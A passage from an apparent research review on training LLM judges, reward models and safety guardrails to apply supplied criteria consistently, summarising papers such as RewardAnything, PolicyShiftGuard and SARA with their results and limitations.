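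Disagreement can also mean that one judge has detected something the other missed. If a response recommends a dangerous dose and only one judge detects it, the rule cancels the low reward that would have trained the model not to repeat the mistake. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend a separate safety audit of models trained this way.

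## Training evaluators to follow the criteria they are given

Unlike better prompts and fixed procedures, training changes the evaluator itself. Researchers train evaluators with two aims. One is to build a single standard into the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so that users never have to state it. The other is to teach the model to apply whatever criteria the prompt supplies.

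An evaluator that takes criteria as input can apply a new standard immediately, but the wording of the criteria may affect its verdicts. An evaluator trained on one fixed standard doesn't have this problem because it receives no criteria, but its owner has to retrain it whenever the standard changes.

Researchers usually test the second kind on criteria that it didn't see in training. Good results show that the skill carries over to new criteria, but they don't establish invariance. Suppose a judge learns from policies in which the word "unless" always introduces a permission. It could handle many new policies correctly by looking for that word, then fail on an equivalent policy that doesn't use it.

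### A standard built into the weights

*Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* is an early example of the first approach. Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023) started from principles for good answers and used each one to build pairs of answers in which one should clearly be better. They called the rules for building these pairs axioms. These axioms specify which answer is better, whereas the logical axioms behind Andrews's penalties specify which verdicts are compatible.

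| Principle | Better answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | More upvotes on a question-and-answer site | Fewer upvotes |
| Relevance | Any answer to the question | An answer to a related question |
| Groundedness | ChatGPT's answer with search results to draw on | ChatGPT's answer without them |
| Truthfulness | ChatGPT's answer | The same answer after a model falsified its claims |
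| Relevant grounding | An answer based on relevant passages | An answer based on irrelevant passages |
| Thoroughness | A model's combination of the two most upvoted answers | An answer with fewer upvotes than both |

The model gives each answer a score f, and training minimises

loss = max(0, λ − [f(better) − f(worse)]).

The loss reaches zero once the better answer's score exceeds the other's by the margin λ. For pairs involving machine-written answers, λ was 0.25, so scores of 1.1 and 1.0 give a loss of 0.15. For pairs of human answers, λ was the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of their upvotes, so an answer with 100 upvotes had to score at least one point higher than an answer with 10 for the loss to be zero. People also checked each type of pair, and the researchers dropped any type in which people preferred the intended winner less than 70% of the time.

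The smallest version had about 220 million parameters. On pairs of answers to difficult research questions, it agreed with the majority of human annotators 66.8% of the time, compared with 38.3% for a version trained on upvotes alone and 65.4% for GPT-4. The lead over GPT-4 is doubtful because GPT-4 rated 8.9% of pairs as ties, which can't match a majority preference. Counting half of those ties as agreements would raise GPT-4's score to about 70%. Coming close to GPT-4 with such a small model was still a strong result in 2023.

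A model can learn something from a training pair other than the principle behind it. After the researchers added the thoroughness pairs, the model scored the combined answer above the most upvoted human answer 97.4% of the time, up from 59.7%. A language model wrote every combined answer and people wrote the alternatives, so the preference model may have learned to recognise machine-written prose. A larger version also scored the combined answer higher 99% of the time, but only 59% when GPT-4's scores set the margins. Rosset and colleagues conclude that even large preference models can overfit to the style and length of machine-written answers.

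The model in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* receives a question, an answer and sometimes supporting evidence, but no criteria. The paper's guidelines define thoroughness partly as "considering the full scope of a question". Rewording that definition wouldn't change the trained model's scores, but neither would replacing it with a request for short answers. Someone who wanted short answers would have to build new training pairs and retrain the model.

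Tests on equivalent rewrites or on newly supplied criteria therefore don't apply to this model. Rosset and colleagues tested whether training on some principles helped with others. Adding the groundedness pairs raised accuracy on the relevant-grounding pairs from 52.8% to 82.3%, before the model had trained on any relevant-grounding pairs. Closely related principles can evidently share a skill, but users still can't request a different principle.

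### Training on many principles

The second approach puts the principle back into the input. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng et al., 2025) trains a reward model, which scores responses so that another model can learn from them. The reward model takes a principle, a user's request and a list of responses, then writes its reasoning, a score for each response and a ranking. It should rank the same two responses differently depending on whether the principle favours brevity or detail.

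The researchers wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, using 150 for training and 50 for testing. Four language models scored and ranked the responses under each principle. A program then looked for the longest ranking in which enough of the models (for example, three of the four) supported every pairwise preference. This produced about 4,000 training examples.

RewardAnything is Qwen3-8B trained with reinforcement learning. For each example, the model generated several evaluations, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely. Accuracy made up 85% of the reward and format 15%. Larger mistakes reduced the accuracy part more. For example, if the consensus scores for three responses are 5, 2 and 1, swapping the first two lowers it more than swapping the last two.

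The table shows how often different evaluators ordered a pair of responses correctly under the 50 unseen principles.

| Evaluator | Correct pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% |
| RewardAnything | 81.9% |
| FsfairX, a reward model trained on fixed preferences | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-8B before this training | 71.3% |
| RewardAnything, trained and tested without principles | 67.4% |
| RewardAnything, trained to imitate the correct evaluations | 62.3% |

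Training clearly helped, and it brought an 8-billion-parameter model close to GPT-4.1. But the version without principles still ordered 67.4% of these pairs correctly, so an evaluator can get many of them right without reading the principle. Ten models of varying ability wrote the responses, and each tried to follow the principle, so the generally better response was often also the one that followed it better. Reading the principle accounts for about 14 of the 32 percentage points by which RewardAnything beats guessing.

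The labels also favour some of the competitors. GPT-4.1 was one of the four models that produced them, and RewardAnything was trained on labels from the same four. The researchers kept only the test rankings that two human checkers both accepted, which limits this bias but doesn't remove it.

Yu and colleagues tested new principles but didn't test equivalent rewrites of the same principle. Even with an accuracy of 81.9%, rewording every principle could reverse the judgments on up to 36% of the pairs without lowering accuracy. In a separate experiment, they varied the priorities and clarity of a principle and found that clear priorities and structured rules generally gave better results. This suggests that the form of a principle still affects a model trained to follow principles. But changing the priorities changes the standard, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of wording.

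### Principles that the evaluator writes

A reward model can also write its own principles for each item. To test whether this helps, *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek, 2025) compares judges with no principles, judges that wrote their own principles, and judges with filtered principles. For the filtered set, GPT-4o wrote principles and scored the responses four times per item, and the researchers kept the principles whose scores matched the known answer. The table gives accuracy on difficult chat comparisons and on tests of following precise instructions.

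| Principles | GPT-4o, chat | GPT-4o, instructions | Gemma-2-27B, chat | Gemma-2-27B, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 56.0% | 59.1% | 56.1% |
| Self-written | 75.9% | 55.6% | 64.0% | 55.8% |
| Filtered | 77.8% | 57.5% | 68.0% | 57.3% |

Self-written principles added 4.9 points for Gemma on chat but made almost no difference in the other three cases. Filtered principles helped in all four cases, though GPT-4o gained less than two points on each test.

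The experiment shows that the choice of principles matters, but the filter relies on the correct answers, so a user couldn't apply it to unlabelled items. A principle that passes the filter may work because it happens to favour the right response to that request, not because it is a good standard. Gemma's filtered principles also came from GPT-4o, a stronger model, which may explain part of Gemma's gain.

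Liu and colleagues responded by training a model to write better principles. For each set of responses, the model wrote principles and a critique, and it received a reward of 1 if the best response got the highest score and −1 otherwise. Although the model writes out a standard each time, that standard comes from the labels it trained on, so this training is closer to the first aim than to the second. The comparison in the table was between principles with different content, and it did not test a user's new criteria or equivalent rewrites of the same criteria.

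### The same image under different policies

RewardAnything's test shows that an evaluator can often succeed by judging general quality. To prevent this, developers of guardrails (judges that decide whether to block content) train them on identical content that carries different labels under different policies. For example, a medical image showing nudity may be acceptable under a policy for health education but forbidden under one for families. The model can't tell from the image alone which label is right, so it has to read the policy.

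In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 2,000 items from 265 images. Each image appears with 7.55 different prompts on average, and 262 of the images are labeled "pass" with some prompts and "block" with others. A prompt contains seven policies, one for each type of risk, such as violence or privacy, and the guardrail should block the image if any of them forbids it.

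Three models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it contained a real weapon or came from a news report. A majority vote settled the disagreements (2.5% of the entries), and code then applied each policy to the recorded facts, so people didn't have to label every combination of image and policy by hand. When an image's label changes from one policy to another, the researchers can therefore trace the change to a specific rule.

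Ordinary measures can make a guardrail that ignores its policy look competent. F1 combines the share of blocked images that are forbidden with the share of forbidden images that are blocked. If half the images are forbidden, blocking everything gives an F1 of 67%. Qwen2.5-VL-3B had an F1 of 65.9% and an accuracy of exactly 50% on policies of the kind used in training. The researchers therefore also tested pairs of prompts with the same image and opposite labels, counting a pair as correct only if the model got both right. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 2% on this measure.

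PolicyShiftGuard trains in two stages. In the first, the model learns to apply sets of policies while the researchers shuffle the order of the policies, their identifiers and the slots assigned to each type of risk. In the second, it sees the same image under a policy that blocks it and one that permits it. If s is the model's score for "block", the key part of the loss is

max(0, m − [s(blocking policy) − s(permitting policy)]),

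where m is a required margin. With a margin of 1 and scores of 2.0 and 1.6, the loss is 0.6, and training pushes the two scores further apart.

The table compares familiar types of policy with 12 policies that the researchers held out of training.

| Model | Accuracy, familiar | Opposite pairs, familiar | Accuracy, held out | Opposite pairs, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.5% | 9.5% | 50.7% | 0.0% |
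| GPT-5.4 | 66.6% | 42.7% | 68.9% | 48.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.1% | 45.4% | 78.3% | 55.9% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86.3% | 73.8% | 69.9% | 70.4% |

PolicyShiftGuard-7B started as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so training had a very large effect. On opposite pairs, it beat the other models in the table under both familiar and held-out policies, although a smaller 3B version did better on the familiar ones (79.0%). But the 7B model's accuracy fell by 16 points on the held-out policies, where Gemini 3 Flash was more accurate without this training. Part of what PolicyShiftGuard learned seems specific to the policies it trained on.

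Its held-out score on opposite pairs is slightly higher than its accuracy, even though the pair score is the stricter measure, because the two figures weight the items differently. The pair score averages over groups of items that share an image and a type of risk, and it leaves out groups in which the correct label never changes.

In the second stage, training with the paired loss raised the 7B model's average F1 from 72.9% to 76.9%, while training on more examples without it lowered F1 to 59.2%. Shuffling the policies in the first stage had raised F1 by 7.2 points but lowered the held-out score on opposite pairs by 9.7.

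Song and colleagues measure how well the guardrail follows new policies, but not whether its verdicts stay the same when a policy is reworded without changing its meaning. Shuffling the order and identifiers of the rules in training should reduce some dependence on layout, but it does not change the wording of each rule. The policies also share a structured English style, and the researchers acknowledge that results may differ for long or legalistic policies.

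### Guardrails for text

*SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to conversations containing text, images or both. Its training data comes closer to what invariance requires, because it includes merged rules and rules with new wording and titles. In other examples, the rule's substance changes, for instance through an added exemption, and the labels are recomputed.

The reported test of changing policies covers only changes to their substance. The table compares the smaller of two ordinary Qwen3-VL models with SingGuard in the mode that checks each rule in writing before giving a verdict.

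| Default label → label under the active policy | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe → unsafe | 52.4% | 75.8% |
| Safe → safe | 94.4% | 91.6% |
| Unsafe → safe | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| Safe → unsafe | 38.0% | 57.0% |
| Average | 64.7% | 74.2% |

All of the improvement comes from cases where the right answer is "unsafe". SingGuard was slightly worse at permitting content that the new policy allowed. The model may have become more likely to answer "unsafe" in general, which could explain part of this pattern but probably not all of it, since it gained about 21 points on the unsafe cases and lost only about 2 on the safe ones. Someone who mainly needs a guardrail to allow more content under a looser policy would gain little from this training.

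In *ADAGUARD*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) also wrote several descriptions of each policy for training. The descriptions differ in scope and requirements as well as phrasing, and some deliberately don't overlap. The guardrail gives a verdict on each policy and can decide for each whether to reason in writing first.

On policies from 20 categories held out of training, AdaGuard scored an F1 of 88.2%, close to the 88.8% of the much larger Gemma-4-26B. But WildGuard, a guardrail with fixed categories, reached 77.5% on the same test, so content that breaks one policy is often recognisable as harmful without close reading of the policy. The scores also combine all the policies for an item into a single verdict, so a guardrail can get credit for flagging an item even if it identifies the wrong policy. Kazemi Rad and colleagues present this as a test of new policies, and it doesn't measure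 the effect of rewording a policy while keeping its meaning.

### When criteria interfere with each other

Training may also help with rubric interference, the tendency of a judge's verdict on one criterion to change when others share its prompt. In an example from *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Qwen3-14B gave a short answer about business ethics 3 out of 5 when factuality was the only criterion, because the idea was accurate but lacked a citation. With two other criteria in the same prompt, it gave the answer 2 out of 5 for factuality and wrote that the answer offered no factual evidence at all.

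The interference generally grows with the number of criteria. On ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions scored from 0 to 4, the average gap between Qwen3-32B's separate and joint scores rose from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight.

Their remedy, SARA, trains the judge to reason about each criterion in a long list as it would if that criterion were alone:

1. The judge evaluates an answer against all the criteria at once, writing an analysis and a verdict for each.
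2. A program cuts the output into one segment per criterion.
3. A second copy of the judge, the teacher, reads each analysis with only the relevant criterion in its prompt and calculates how likely each next token would be.
4. Training moves the judge's own token probabilities towards the teacher's.

The teacher changes slowly, keeping 99.9% of its weights at each step and taking the rest from the judge, so that the target doesn't shift abruptly. A separate loss term keeps the verdicts and formatting close to what the teacher would produce with all the criteria present. The method, a form of self-distillation, needs no human labels or stronger model.

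Before training, only 22% of ResearchQA answers kept all their scores when Qwen3-8B judged the criteria together instead of separately. SARA raised this to 59%. It also raised the share that kept all their scores when the criteria were shuffled, from 30% to 59%, and when criteria from unrelated questions were added, from 26% to 62%. Training had included both of these changes to the list, so the last two results don't show how well SARA works for other kinds of change.

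The skill carried over to other material. After training on ResearchQA, Qwen3-14B's separate and joint verdicts agreed more often on a general benchmark (82% of criteria, up from 72%) and slightly more often on medical conversations (89%, up from 87%). The largest judge, Qwen3-32B, did not improve on medical conversations even when trained on them.

SARA assumes that the judge's separate verdicts are better than its joint ones, which isn't always true. On medical conversations, Qwen3-8B's joint verdicts agreed with GPT-4.1's more often than its separate verdicts did before training (77.3% against 72.9%), and training lowered the joint verdicts' agreement to 73.1%. The researchers describe quality as preserved or improved, which fits Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.1 8B but not this case. They acknowledge that a related criterion may sometimes provide useful context.

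SARA was tested on one kind of equivalent rewrite, shuffling a list of independent criteria, but not on rewording them. It also differs from the filtering in *RAR²*, which discards unstable verdicts but leaves the judge unchanged.

### Training directly for invariance

If researchers can identify pairs of prompts that deserve the same response, they can train a model to treat them alike. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to models that answer users, not to judges. The prompts in each pair differ only in a person's race or gender. The researchers worked with domain experts to write a labelling policy that separates pairs where this difference should matter from pairs where it shouldn't, so that the model wouldn't learn to ignore relevant facts.

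The training signal still comes from a judge, in this case a reward model. On average, this study's reward model gave the same response a higher reward when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the answering model more helpful but also made its answers to the two prompts in a pair differ more.

The reward model may use a different scale for each prompt, so comparing average rewards across the two prompts doesn't isolate the quality of the responses. The researchers' best method instead scores both sets of responses under one prompt. Under the prompt about a woman, it scores the responses written for her and those written for the man, with the gendered words swapped. If their average rewards are 3.0 and 2.4, the penalty is half the squared gap, ½ × 0.6² = 0.18. The method then does the same under the prompt about the man and adds the two penalties.

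Every method Demir and colleagues tried slowed the growth of bias, but none prevented it. One alternative trained the model to give each next token a similar probability under both prompts. It did well on multiple-choice and yes/no tests but much worse on open-ended answers, which began alike and then diverged. That weakness may matter less for a judge that returns only a label, though they didn't test one. They left the reward model unchanged and plan to develop reward models that ignore irrelevant demographic cues. They also didn't test new criteria for a judge or equivalent rewrites of criteria.

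The same idea could be applied to PolicyShiftGuard, whose paired loss does not penalise a judge for changing its score when a policy is only reworded. Suppose a judge's score for "unsafe" is 2.0 under a strict policy, 0.5 under a lenient one and 0.8 under an equivalent rewrite of the strict policy. With a margin of 1, the paired loss is zero because 2.0 exceeds 0.5 by more than 1, even though the rewrite moved the score most of the way to the lenient one. Adding the squared difference between the scores under the strict policy and its rewrite, (2.0 − 0.8)² = 1.44, would penalise that change, while the original loss would still keep the strict and lenient scores apart.

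Pairs like those Weng and colleagues used to test safety judges could provide both kinds of example, if people check the equivalent ones as strictly. The test should include types of rewrite that were absent from training, because a judge trained only on synonyms may still change its verdict when someone moves an exception to the front.
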